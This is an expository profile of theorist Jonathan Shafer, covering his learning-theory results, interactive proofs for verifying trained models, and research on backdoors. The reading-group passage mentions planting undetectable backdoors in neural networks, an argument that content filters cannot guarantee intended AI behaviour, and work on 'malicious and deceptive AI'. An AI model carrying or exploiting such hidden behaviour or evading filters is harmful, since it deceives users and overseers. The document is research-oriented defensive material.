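# Jonathan Shafer: career and research on learning theory, verification of machine learning and defence against backdoors

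## Shafer's education, posts and stated aims

Jonathan Shafer is a theoretical computer scientist who works on machine learning. He received his PhD from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and then became a postdoctoral associate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Most of his papers are on learning theory, the study of how much data a program needs to learn something and when good results on that data will carry over to new cases. A smaller group is on verification, or how a customer can check a model that someone else trained, with fewer resources than training one would take. In 2025 he and three cryptographers also published a paper on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors on selected inputs in a model that is accurate on average. The paper gives ways to remove a backdoor without first checking whether there is one.

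### From Tel Aviv to MIT

According to his homepage, Shafer did his undergraduate studies in the Lautman Interdisciplinary Program at Tel Aviv University. He stayed there for an MSc under Amir Shpilka and Amir Yehudayoff. Between 2015 and 2017 he taught computational linguistics, first as a teaching assistant and then, in spring 2017, as an instructor while the course's professor was on sabbatical. His first two conference papers, both from 2018, concern how much information about its training data a learning algorithm's output must contain. He wrote both with Yehudayoff and Ido Nachum, and Shay Moran and Raef Bassily were also co-authors on one.

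By spring 2019 he was a teaching assistant in computability and complexity at Berkeley. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supervised his PhD. Shafer (2023) calls having her as an adviser "a story of breathtaking and benevolent luck" in his dissertation, *Topics in the Theory of Learning*, submitted that fall. The other committee members were Peter Bartlett, Moran and Avishay Tal. In the acknowledgments, Shafer also thanks Robert Kleinberg for hosting him at Cornell, Guy Rothblum at the Weizmann Institute and Moran at the Technion. The dissertation compiles five joint papers, two on learning, two on verification and one on stability, which is roughly how little an algorithm's output depends on the particular data it was given.

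Shafer was at MIT by the fall of 2025 at the latest, working with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan. In January 2026 he gave the same lecture, *From Learning Theory to Cryptography*, at several Israeli departments. The Technion announced his appearance on 5 January as a "Job Talk", so he was looking for a faculty position. Oded Goldreich, a complexity theorist at the Weizmann Institute, also took the lecture for an interview talk. He considers it abusive to require such talks of candidates, but wrote that Shafer had turned his into "an educational opportunity", and praised the results on classical learning theory and on verification. The latest evidence that Shafer was at MIT is a set of lecture slides, *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, dated March 2026.

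### Collaborators and the turn to verification

Shafer's collaborators come from two fields that do not overlap much. Yehudayoff and Moran work in learning theory. Yehudayoff has worked with Shafer since Shafer's MSc, and Moran co-wrote one of the earliest papers, three from the dissertation and one of the latest. Steve Hanneke, another learning theorist, co-wrote the papers on how fast errors fall as data accumulate.

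Goldwasser and Rothblum brought expertise in cryptography and proof systems. Goldwasser is one of the inventors of the interactive proof, a conversation in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. An honest prover succeeds, and a cheating one almost always fails. Rothblum works on versions for very large inputs. *Doubly Sub-linear Interactive Proofs of Proximity*, by Amir, Goldreich and Rothblum, studies proofs in which the prover reads only a small part of a huge input and the verifier reads even less. As a result, the verifier learns only that the claim is approximately true. Verifying a trained model is a similar problem, where the huge object is the source of the data and nobody expects more than approximate truth.

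Shafer was working on the verification of machine learning early in his PhD. He lists talks on *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* at Tel Aviv University on 16 January 2020 and at the Weizmann Institute three days later. The paper, with Goldwasser, Rothblum and Yehudayoff, followed in April 2020, more than three years before he finished his dissertation. In *The Emerging Role of Cryptography in Trustworthy AI*, Goldwasser (2020) observed that a success in cryptography had often served as an example of something machine learning could not do, and vice versa. She thought the goals of the two fields had now converged, and named the verification of models among the problems cryptographers should take up. The titles of Shafer's MSc papers show no sign of an interest in cryptography, so this part of his work probably came from his adviser, though he has not said so himself.

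Shafer has continued his older work, so "turn" is perhaps too strong a word. Of the twelve papers on his homepage, eight are on learning theory, three on verification and one on backdoors. In 2025 he had two learning-theory papers and one verification paper at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and one of the learning-theory papers was a runner-up for best paper.

Shafer organizes MIT's reading group on machine learning and cryptography with Goldwasser, Yael Kalai, Neekon Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, and he and Vafa handle inquiries. The talks are mostly about what one can prove, or prove impossible, concerning the safety of AI systems. In October 2025 Vafa showed how someone who trains a neural network could plant a backdoor that leaves no statistical trace even in the network's full description. A week earlier, Shafer and others hosted a talk by Greg Gluch, a postdoctoral researcher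 at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. In *What Can Cryptography Tell Us About AI?*, Gluch used cryptographic assumptions to argue that nobody can make an AI system act as people intend merely by putting a filter for harmful content around it, without looking inside. Other sessions covered watermarks for AI-generated text, why language models make things up, and how to combine several models so that the result is about as safe as the safest few.

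In spring 2026, the cryptographers Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan turned much of this material into an MIT course, *Cryptography and Machine Learning*. The schedule lists Shafer as the guest lecturer on 5 and 10 February. He covered the basics of machine learning: classification, regression, generation, and the kinds of access to data a learner may have. Later weeks dealt with verification, backdoors, alignment and privacy.

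### The argument of the dissertation's preface

Shafer's only extended account of his reasons for this research is a historical argument in the preface to his dissertation. It begins with Mary, Queen of Scots, who was beheaded after her enemies broke a cipher she trusted. For centuries, people devised codes and declared them unbreakable, others broke them, and the users suffered. The Vigenère cipher was called *le chiffre indéchiffrable* until Kasiski broke it for good in 1863. In the twentieth century, computer science made it possible to define precisely what makes a cipher secure, and so to prove that one is. Shafer compares such proofs to Euclid's theorems, which hold today as they did in Alexandria. He notes that Goldwasser and Silvio Micali received the 2012 Turing Award for laying these foundations.

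He thinks artificial intelligence is still at the stage of the unbreakable cipher. He quotes a 1954 news report in which IBM expected machines to be translating all languages within a few years, and Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would do any human work within twenty years. By 1973, the Lighthill report, a British review of the field, described disappointment among its researchers. Funding dried up, and cycles of boom and bust have followed. The preface then turns to the summer of 2023, when two Manhattan lawyers had to pay a $5,000 fine for a brief full of court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and San Francisco asked regulators to halt the expansion of driverless taxis after the cars had obstructed emergency vehicles dozens of times.

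Shafer devotes one sentence to existential risk. Beginning with the word "Disturbingly", he notes that many people now discuss whether AI could threaten the existence of humanity, and he cites books by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell. He gives no probability and no argument of his own about how such a catastrophe might happen. In the next sentence he mentions a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, in which prominent researchers and people from the industry asked for a moratorium on building larger models. He quotes the letter's phrase about an "out-of-control race" between AI labs but does not say whether he agreed with the call for a moratorium.

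Shafer writes that AI systems fail and surprise people for many reasons, and that a major one is the field's lack of a solid mathematical foundation. He says practitioners make progress by trial and error and cannot fully explain, even afterward, why one design worked and another did not. He believes that "a solid mathematical theory of AI is both beneficial and possible", but he claims much less for his dissertation, in which the research tries to "chip away" at a few parts of the problem.

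The analogy with cryptography needs some care. Most proofs in cryptography are conditional. They show that breaking a cipher would require solving a problem that everyone believes is hard, though nobody has proved it. Shafer allows for this when he writes that modern ciphers rest on proof "to a large extent". A bigger difference is that cryptographers design their ciphers to make a proof possible, while theorists have to take large neural networks as they come out of a training process that nobody designed with a proof in mind. The preface does not discuss this. Shafer's work on verification and backdoors avoids part of this difficulty by attaching the guarantee to a procedure outside the model, such as an exchange of messages that checks it, so the proof does not need to explain what goes on inside the network. That is much less than the mathematical theory of AI that Shafer hopes for in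 the preface, though it may be a more practical aim.

The preface is mainly about systems that fail because nobody understands them, but by 2026 Shafer's emphasis had moved. In the abstract of his January lecture, he calls ensuring that AI systems behave as intended "a central challenge" and adds that provable guarantees are especially valuable against malicious adversaries. In the version that Goldreich posted, Shafer lists two directions for future work: generalization in generative models, which produce text or images, and "AI alignment against malicious and deceptive AI", where the adversary would be the AI system itself. He does not forecast when such systems might arrive, and neither the preface nor the abstract recommends any policy.

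### The basic terms, with one example

The theorems all use a few definitions, and one example can illustrate most of them. Suppose a hospital wants to predict whether a patient has a certain disease from one blood measurement, a number x between 0 and 1. A **model** (also called a *hypothesis* in the papers) is a function that assigns a label to each input, here 1 for "ill" and 0 for "healthy". The hospital considers only threshold models, which predict 1 exactly when x is at least some cutoff t. These models, one for every t, form a class, which theorists usually write as H.

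Patients come from a source that the hospital cannot fully observe, called the **population distribution**, D. Each draw from D gives an input and its true label. A model's **loss** is its average error on D, or the probability that it mislabels the next patient. Because the hospital does not know D, it cannot compute the loss and can only estimate it from the labeled examples it collects.

The number of labeled examples needed to reach a stated guarantee is the **sample complexity**. It is easy to bound when some cutoff t* is exactly right. The hospital collects n examples and sets its own cutoff at the smallest measurement it has seen in an ill patient. This cutoff can only be too high, so the mistakes are all ill patients whose values fall between t* and the hospital's cutoff. For the loss to exceed ε, all n examples must have missed the stretch just above t* that holds a fraction ε of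 the population. The chance of that is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). Taking n = ln(1/δ)/ε brings it below δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, n rounds up to 93 patients for any D.

Real blood tests are not like this. Two patients with the same reading can have different diagnoses, and then no cutoff is perfect. Perhaps the best one still errs on 10% of patients. It would be unreasonable to ask the hospital for a loss near zero, so the definition asks it to do nearly as well as the best model in the class. Writing L_D(h) for the loss of a model h, and Opt_H for the smallest loss that any model in H achieves, the requirement is

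L_D(h) ≤ Opt_H + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

This is **agnostic PAC learning**. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where δ corresponds to "probably" and ε to "approximately". "Agnostic" means that the learner assumes nothing about whether a perfect model exists. Learning without that assumption takes much more data. Under a standard bound, estimating the loss of just one fixed cutoff to within 0.05, with 99% confidence, requires about 1,060 patients instead of 93. The learner now has to distinguish error rates that are close together, such as 10% and 15%. The uncertainty in an estimated rate shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving ε quadruples the number of examples needed.

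Sample complexity also depends on how flexible the class is, usually measured by its **VC dimension**, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because moving the cutoff can give a single point either label, but no cutoff labels the lower of two points 1 and the higher 0. If the hospital instead predicts illness when x falls inside some interval, it can label two points in all four ways but cannot label three points 1, 0, 1, so intervals have VC dimension 2. Unions of k intervals have VC dimension 2k.

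A more flexible class of models needs more data. Suppose a class can label some set of d points in every possible way, the population is spread evenly over those points, and the true labels were chosen by coin flips. A learner that has seen half the points has no information about the labels of the other half, so it will get about half of those wrong, for a loss of about 1/4, even though the class contains a perfect model. In general, the number of examples that agnostic learning requires grows in proportion to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², where d is the VC dimension. If d is infinite, no finite number of examples is enough for every distribution.

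Two features of these definitions matter in all of Shafer's work with them. Loss is an average, so a model can have a loss of one in a thousand and still be wrong on every input an attacker chooses. The VC bound holds for the worst possible population, but a hospital faces only one population, on which learning may be much easier.

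## Results on how much data learning needs and when performance can be predicted

### Learners that reveal little about their data

A small VC dimension is one reason to trust a model on new data. Shafer's first two papers are about a different reason. If the finished model reveals almost nothing about the training examples, the learning algorithm cannot have memorized them, and the error on those examples should be a fair guide to the loss. Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, measured what a model reveals by its mutual information with the training set, which is roughly the number of bits the two share on average. They proved that if a learner reveals at most b bits about n examples, the chance that its training error and its loss differ by more than ε is less than

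(b + 1)/(2nε² − 1).

For 2 bits, 10,000 examples and ε = 0.05, this comes to about 6%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 60,000 examples. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/δ, whereas under the VC bound it grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. A better proof could not remove this dependence, because the paper also constructs a learner that reveals a constant number of bits and still, with probability at least 1/n, outputs a model that is wrong half the time.

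Some very easy classes have no learner of this kind. Suppose the hospital's blood test has N possible readings, and the learner must output a threshold that makes no mistakes on the training data. Bassily and colleagues showed that for some population the output reveals at least on the order of (log log N)/n² bits, a bound that shrinks as the sample size n grows. Nachum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2018), in *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning*, removed the n² from this bound. They observed that shuffling the examples before learning never increases what the output reveals, so a learner designed to reveal little can ignore their order. They also proved that the information revealed adds up across separate problems. For d threshold problems over N readings in total, the learner has to reveal on the order of d·log log(N/d) bits.

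In practice log log N is tiny (6 when N is 2⁶⁴), but it has no upper limit. On a continuous scale, therefore, no learner that outputs an error-free threshold can limit the information it reveals to a fixed number of bits, though 93 patients are enough to learn a threshold on any scale. A learner that reveals little about its training data is guaranteed to generalize, but many learners that reveal more also generalize. The difficulty also depends on the learner not knowing how the inputs are distributed. Bassily and colleagues showed that a learner that does know this can reveal only about d·log n bits, where d is the VC dimension, however large N is.

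### Learning curves for a single population

In the 1990s András Antos and Gábor Lugosi raised a related complaint about the VC bound. For a class of VC dimension d that contains a perfect model, the worst-case loss after n examples falls like d/n, but the population that produces the worst loss can differ for each n.

For example, a class might be able to label 11 points in every possible way, in a population where ten of the points have probability 0.1% each and the eleventh has the remaining 99%. After 1,000 examples, the learner has missed any given rare point with probability of about 37% and can only guess the label of a point it has missed, so the expected loss is about 0.0018. Ten times as much data cuts the loss by a factor of about 8,000, rather than the factor of ten suggested by the d/n rate, because the chance of still having missed a given rare point is now about 1 in 22,000.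 Making the problem hard again at 10,000 examples requires a new population with rarer points. The loss falls exponentially on each fixed population, while the d/n curve follows the worst population at each sample size.

Antos and Lugosi asked how large d′ can be, for a given class, such that every learning algorithm has some single population on which its expected loss is at least d′/n for infinitely many n. They answered this for particular classes, including half-spaces (models that split the inputs with a flat boundary), and showed that the VC dimension does not determine the answer in general. Much later, *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020), by Bousquet, Hanneke, Moran, van Handel and Yehudayoff, showed that for any class with at least three models, the best achievable loss falls either exponentially, like 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly. It left open how the constants in these rates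 depend on the class and the population.

Shafer joined three of them and another co-author for the next step. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves*, defined the Vapnik–Chervonenkis–Littlestone (VCL) dimension, which combines the VC idea of labeling a set of points in every way with the branching trees of online learning, explained below. It is never larger than the VC dimension. If it has a finite value d, the best expected loss satisfies

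Ω(d)/n ≤ loss ≤ O(d)/n + C·e^(−cn).

The symbols Ω and O hide constant factors that are the same for every class and every population. For any learning algorithm, there is a single population on which the lower bound holds for infinitely many n. The upper bound holds for the paper's algorithm on every population and for every n, with C and c depending on both the class and the population. When d is 0, as in the example with 11 points, only the exponential term remains. So the answer to Antos and Lugosi's question is the VCL dimension, up to a constant factor.

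The theorem assumes that some model in the class is perfect. It would not help the hospital decide how many patients to recruit, because C and c depend on a population the hospital does not know, so the hospital cannot tell when the exponential term has become negligible. The result is instead useful for explaining why learning often goes much better than the VC bound suggests, and which classes can never do better than a 1/n rate. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) has since applied the same kind of analysis to the standard method, which picks a model with the fewest training errors.

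The paper also proves that the lower bound holds even for a learner with unlimited unlabeled data, which is usually much cheaper than labeled data. The inputs in the hard population follow a distribution that depends only on the class, so the bound applies even to a learner that knows this distribution exactly.

### Online learning with the inputs known in advance

Unlabeled data is more useful in online learning, where there is no population. Inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner predicts each label before seeing it. An adversary chooses both the inputs and the labels, but some model in the class must fit all the labels so far. The number of mistakes the adversary can force on even the best learner is the **Littlestone dimension** of the class, named after Nick Littlestone, who introduced this game in 1987. The adversary's strategy can be drawn as a tree with an input at the root,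 a branch for each label, another input at the end of each branch, and so on. If every path through the tree fits some model in the class, the adversary can follow the tree downward and declare every prediction wrong. The Littlestone dimension is the number of levels in the tallest such tree.

For thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1, the tree can continue forever. The adversary presents 1/2, declares the prediction wrong, then does the same at the midpoint of whichever half can still contain the cutoff. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the learner makes 1,000 mistakes. Thresholds therefore have infinite Littlestone dimension, although their VC dimension is 1 and they are about the easiest class to learn from random examples.

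In 1995 Shai Ben-David, Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour proposed a milder game, now known as transductive online learning. The adversary has to announce the whole sequence of inputs at the start, and only the labels stay hidden. Hanneke, Moran and Shafer (2023), in *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning*, give the example of an airport that knows its flight schedule well in advance but must guess, day by day, whether passport control will be busy. They proved that as the number of inputs n grows, the smallest number of mistakes the learner can guarantee behaves in one of three ways:

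| Class of models | Mistakes on n inputs |
|---|---|
| Infinite VC dimension | n |
| Finite VC dimension, infinite Littlestone dimension | proportional to log n |
| Finite Littlestone dimension | at most a constant |

Thresholds belong in the middle row. Suppose the adversary announces 1,000 points. The cutoff can fall below all of them, above all of them or in one of the 999 gaps, so only 1,001 labelings are possible. The learner predicts by majority vote among the labelings that still fit, a method called halving. Each mistake therefore rules out at least half of the remaining labelings. After nine mistakes at most one is left, because 1,001 divided by 2⁹ is less than 2, and the learner makes no more mistakes. In the original game, it made 1,000 mistakes in the same number of rounds.

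No learner can guarantee fewer than nine mistakes, because the adversary can list the middle point first, then the quarter points, then the eighths, and so on, forcing one mistake at each of nine levels. If the points came from left to right instead, the learner could predict 0 until it saw a 1, then predict 1 forever, and make at most one mistake.

The halving argument extends to any class with finite VC dimension d, because such a class can label n points in at most (Cn/d)^d ways, where C is a constant. Hanneke and colleagues also proved versions for any finite number of labels and for labels that need not fit any model. In the latter case, the expected number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best model grows roughly as √(dn).

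For the bottom row of the table, they knew that the constant is at most the Littlestone dimension and at least about its logarithm, which is an enormous gap. Chase, Hanneke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning*, a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, closed it. Write d for the Littlestone dimension, which is now the number of mistakes in the original game. Their theorem has two parts:

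- For every class, the adversary in the transductive game can force Ω(√d) mistakes.
- For every d, there is a class of Littlestone dimension d for which the learner makes only O(√d) mistakes.

With d = 65,536 and constant factors ignored, the earlier lower bound was 16 mistakes, and the best known example of a class that gets easier still required about 43,700. The most favorable classes actually require around 256. Some classes get no easier, such as those containing every possible labeling of d points, because the adversary can list those points and force d mistakes in either game.

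The proof of the lower bound counts the models that still fit the labels given so far. The adversary starts with 2^d models, one for each path through a tree with d levels. If nearly all the remaining models give the same next label, the adversary uses that label, which rules out almost none of them. If a fraction of at least about 2^(−√d) gives the other label, the adversary declares the learner wrong, which shrinks the set by a factor of at most about 2^(√d). Chase and colleagues arrange the inputs so that only one model is left at the end. Reducing 2^d models to one therefore takes at least about √d mistakes.

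For the upper bound, they needed a class that is hard in the original game and easy in the transductive one. Their construction uses the fact that some codes are easier to guess than others. If someone writes a number between 0 and 63 in binary, an adversary can make all six guesses wrong. If they write it as 64 digits with a single 1 marking the number, a guesser who always answers 0 makes at most one mistake and learns just as much. In the new class, each model has its required labels along one path through the tree, and elsewhere it labels almost everything 0, with rare 1s placed at random. The learner predicts 0 away from the path, rarely makes a mistake, and gradually identifies the model before it has to predict on the path. The adversary can try to prevent this by listing inputs on the path early or by hiding which ones they are, and most of the proof deals with these tactics.

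In his NeurIPS talk of the same title (2025), Shafer's short answer to whether unlabeled data helps in classification is "no" for PAC learning and "yes" for online learning. So far, the "yes" shows only what is possible in principle. The new class needs a set of about 2^d inputs, and nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can achieve √d mistakes. Finite Littlestone dimension is also a strong condition. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) uses thresholds to illustrate why classes that meet it are "somewhat contrived".

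### When a generalization bound can be tight

A **generalization bound** is an upper limit on a trained model's loss on new data, usually the training error plus a penalty calculated from the model and the training set. For large neural networks, many known bounds are too loose to be useful, and some do not rule out a loss as bad as guessing. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks to compare over 40 candidate measures of generalization, and reported some promising measures and some surprising failures.

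In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023, published at ICLR 2024), Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to expect such failures. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true loss for every learning algorithm and every population, and they proved that no bound of the usual form can be uniformly tight in the overparameterized setting. They use "overparameterized" to mean that no algorithm can reliably learn the populations under consideration from the available number of examples, whereas the term normally refers to models with more parameters than training examples.

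The main numerical result applies to a class of large VC dimension d and a training set of at most d/2 examples. As before, the class can label d equally likely points in every way. The learner trains on at most half of them and outputs a model h that fits those examples. The learner may favor h whatever the data, and h may be exactly right, so the loss is 0. Or the learner may have picked h at random from all the models that fit, in which case the loss is about 1/4 or more, as with the coin-flip labels in the earlier example. The model and training set are the same in both cases, so any formula based on them gives the same estimate. No estimate is within 1/8 of both 0 and 1/4, so a formula that is usually accurate in the first case must fail on about half of all pairings of a learner and a labeling.

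One way to estimate how well a model will perform on new data is to hold back some labeled examples and test it on them. Gastpar and colleagues accept that this works, but point out that it measures performance only after the fact and gives little insight into why an algorithm generalizes. Another approach is to let the bound depend on the algorithm. If we know that the learner would have chosen h regardless of the data, the training error is already a good estimate of h's error on new data.

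For bounds of this second type, the paper proves that if an algorithm does well on one suitable part of a rich class, no bound can be tight for that algorithm on every population. The main example is parity functions, which give the label 1 when an odd number of certain input bits are 1. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so choosing the wrong one gives a loss of 1/2. Suppose an algorithm has fewer examples than there are input bits, and outputs a parity from a favored family whenever one fits. Its loss may be 0 if the true parity is in the family, but a member of the family may also fit when the true parity is outside it, and the data can look the same in both cases. The paper proves that any estimate of such an algorithm's loss must be off by at least 0.25 at least 14% of the time for some parity. In a version with 11 labels, the estimate is off by about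 0.45 at least 40% of the time, while flipping a coin would fail 50% of the time.

These results don't show that a particular bound is loose for a particular network trained on real photographs, or that the network will perform badly. The proofs use populations whose labels may be unrelated to the inputs, unlike those of real photographs. The results can still apply to networks, since certain architectures provably learn suitable sets of parities with stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method. The paper openly acknowledges that one could doubt whether its definition of overparameterization fits the cases people care about, or whether uniform tightness matters at all. It recommends that anyone who proposes a bound for large models state which populations or algorithms the bound is supposed to be tight for, which seems right under any of these readings.

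The sequel, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), does this by fixing a collection of populations in advance. It examines whether one can estimate an algorithm's loss from the training set for most populations in the collection, rather than for all conceivable ones. The answer depends on **algorithmic stability**, or how little the result changes when the training data change. Algorithms whose loss is stable enough have tight bounds, but certain built-in preferences make an algorithm unstable and rule out such bounds. The paper also relates tight bounds to the conditional variance of the loss. Roughly, one can predict an algorithm's loss if and only if it would be similar across all the populations that could have produced the training set. Applying this to a real network would still require showing that its training is stable in this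 sense, on a collection of populations that plausibly includes the real one.

*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (Moran, Schefler and Shafer, 2023) shows how a number of competing definitions of stability are related. Each definition compares the models a learner outputs with a reference distribution over models. Known results show that several definitions are equivalent when the reference may depend on the population. These include low mutual information and approximate differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect the output. Equivalence here means that if a class has a learner meeting one definition, it also has a learner, perhaps a different one, meeting the others. A class has such learners exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. The paper proves a similar equivalence for definitions that use one reference for all populations, including the stricter "pure"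 form of differential privacy. Thresholds on the real line have no stable learner in either sense.

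## Interactive proofs that check a trained model

A buyer with fresh labeled data can test how well a model performs without needing a generalization bound. In a lecture in March 2026, Shafer gave an example in which testing is not enough. A seller asks $1,000,000 for a model and reports that it is 80% accurate on held-out data. The buyer can check that figure with about 1,060 labeled examples, as many as the hospital would need to test a single cutoff, however complicated the model is. But the buyer still doesn't know whether 80% is good. The labels may be so noisy that nobody could do better, or a competent seller might have reached 95%.

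Shafer advises the buyer to compare the model with a benchmark, such as the best model in some class. The obvious way to find the benchmark is to collect a lot of data and train a model, which is the work the buyer hoped to outsource.

### What PAC verification guarantees

A taste test can be a simple interactive proof. Suppose a man says he can tell two brands of cola apart by taste, and a friend who can't wants proof. The friend secretly flips a coin to choose a brand, pours it, and asks which it is. Someone guessing would be right half the time, so his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. If the man does it, the friend is convinced, though still unable to taste the difference. The test works because the friend knows the right answers and the man cannot predict them.

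Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, applied this idea to trained models and named it **PAC verification**. The verifier (the buyer) can draw some labeled examples from the population distribution D. The prover (the seller) has more examples, or a better kind of access to D. They exchange messages, and at the end the verifier either outputs a model h or rejects. A class H is PAC verifiable if some verifier and some honest prover meet two conditions for every D and every choice of ε and δ:

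- Completeness: with the honest prover, the verifier outputs a model with L_D(h) ≤ Opt_H + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Soundness: with any prover at all, even a dishonest one with unlimited computing power, the verifier either rejects or outputs a model with L_D(h) ≤ Opt_H + ε, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

A verifier could meet both conditions by ignoring the prover and learning a model on its own. The definition is therefore interesting only when the verifier needs less data than a learner would, or data that is easier to obtain.

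Cryptographers already had methods for proving that a seller ran a given program on a given input. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that such a proof isn't enough for the buyer, because the seller might run the agreed training program correctly on skewed data, or the program might get stuck on a poor model. PAC verification protects the buyer in both cases because its guarantee concerns the model's loss on D, regardless of how the seller produced the model.

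The buyer still has to choose D and H sensibly. D must be the population on which they will use the model, and the guarantee no longer holds if that population changes. If H is a poor class, a poor model passes. For example, a hospital gains little from the best cutoff on one blood measurement if five measurements would predict the disease far better. Because loss is an average, a model that passes may still contain a backdoor.

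Verification is easy when H contains a perfect model, because the benchmark is then zero and the buyer only has to measure the model's own loss. A constant multiple of 1/ε² examples is enough, and the buyer accepts if the model errs on a fraction of at most 0.9ε of them. Learning such a model takes at least on the order of d/ε examples, where d is the VC dimension. Since d can be arbitrarily large, so can the saving. The agnostic case, where H may not contain a perfect model, is hard because the seller has to show that no other model in the class does much better.

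### Proving that no model does much better

For threshold models, the seller can do this with a short message. Suppose the hospital is considering a model with a cutoff of 0.5 that errs on 20% of patients. The seller points out that 10% of all patients are ill with a reading below 0.5, and another 10% are healthy with a reading of 0.5 or more. Any cutoff below 0.5 mislabels the whole healthy group, and any cutoff of 0.5 or above mislabels the whole ill group, so every threshold errs on at least 10% of patients. The hospital can confirm the size of the two groups with a modest sample.

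This shows only that the model's loss is at most twice the best possible, since the model errs on 20% and the message rules out anything below 10%. Goldwasser and colleagues accept this weaker guarantee, L_D(h) ≤ 2·Opt_H + ε. They prove that the buyer can save data for a class in which the range of inputs is split into d stretches, each with its own cutoff. The seller sends d pairs of groups, and the buyer tests all the claimed sizes at once, using on the order of √d examples, up to logarithmic factors. Estimating each group's size separately would take on the order of d examples, which is no better than learning.

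The square root comes from the birthday paradox, the fact that among 23 people two probably share a birthday. Counting repeats is a much quicker way to test whether a die with 10,000 faces is fair than rolling it until every face has come up many times, because a fair die produces fewer repeats than any loaded one. The number of pairs of rolls grows with the square of the number of rolls, so the first repeat usually appears after a hundred or so rolls. An *identity test* extends this idea to check data against any distribution that someone has written down.

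The extra factor of two in the guarantee does not explain the saving. The paper proves that, without the seller, learning to within that factor and estimating Opt_H each still take on the order of d examples, up to logarithmic factors. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest using such protocols to check certain scientific studies with less new data than a full replication would need.

### The interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol

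Sometimes the seller has a better kind of data than the buyer. A company with a laboratory might be able to choose any input and find out its label, which theorists call a query, while the buyer sees only random examples. Goldwasser and colleagues give a protocol for this situation that covers *Fourier-sparse* functions of n bits. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, which test whether certain bits add up to an odd number. A parity's weight measures how much better than chance it agrees with the function, so a weight of 0.1 means agreement on 55% of inputs. The function is sparse if only a few weights are nonzero. Under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn these functions from random examples alone.

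The buyer can estimate any single weight from random examples, but there are 2ⁿ parities to consider. The seller could send a list of those with large weights. An unnecessary entry does no harm, because the buyer will find that its weight is small, but the buyer has no direct way to notice a missing one. In 1989 Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published an algorithm that finds every parity with a large weight, but it needs queries. In the interactive version, the buyer runs the algorithm, the seller answers the queries, and the buyer hides some questions with known answers among them:

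1. The buyer takes a few random examples, secretly picks one of the n bit positions, and flips that bit in every example.
2. The buyer sends the seller a scrambled description of a larger set, which contains every point that one can make by adding the flipped examples together bit by bit (with 1 + 1 = 0).
3. The seller flips each of the n bits in turn at every point in this set, queries the function at the resulting inputs, and returns all the answers.
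4. Flipping the secret bit a second time restores the buyer's original examples, so their labels are among the answers. The buyer rejects if any of them is wrong.
5. The buyer then looks for parities with large weights. A parity's values on a few points determine its values on the whole set, so the buyer can try every possibility. For each one, they compare the parity's value at a point with the seller's answer for the same point with bit i flipped. If the two usually differ, bit i belongs to the parity.
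6. After many rounds, the buyer merges the lists, estimates the weight of every parity on them from random examples, and outputs the weighted sum.

The seller doesn't know which bit the buyer flipped, so it cannot tell which answers the buyer can check. To hide a parity of weight τ, the seller has to falsify more than a fraction τ/4 of the answers for at least one bit position. The buyer catches this with probability at least roughly τ/(4n) per round, so the number of rounds needed is proportional to n/τ.

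With 100 bits and τ = 0.1, each round uses only 26 of the buyer's examples, but the seller must return about 6.7 billion answers per round, for thousands of rounds. The protocol is efficient in theory, because the work grows only polynomially, but it is impractical in this form. It also requires that all inputs be equally likely and that the labels contain no noise. Still, it shows that a buyer with the cheaper kind of data can sometimes check a model that they could not have learned from that data.

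### How much data verification can save

Verification does not always take fewer examples than learning. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class with about d² possible inputs, in which each model labels half of the inputs 1 and the other half 0. If every true label is 1, a model errs exactly where it predicts 0, so the best model is the one whose 0s fall on the rarest inputs. To confirm that a model is close to the best, the buyer has to find out which inputs are rare, which takes on the order of d examples, about as many as learning. The proof assumes that the buyer must end up with a model from the class.

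In *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, Mutreja and Shafer (2023) proved a limit on the saving possible for other classes. For every class of VC dimension d, the buyer needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples. The argument uses d equally likely inputs that the class can label in every way. If each label is a fresh coin flip, every model errs half the time. If each input instead has one label that comes up slightly more often, a model that predicts those labels has a loss of about 1/2 − ε, but a dishonest seller can pretend the labels are coin flips. The buyer gets no evidence of an input's more likely label until that input turns up more than once, so the birthday paradox also applies here. The bound holds even if the seller knows the population perfectly.

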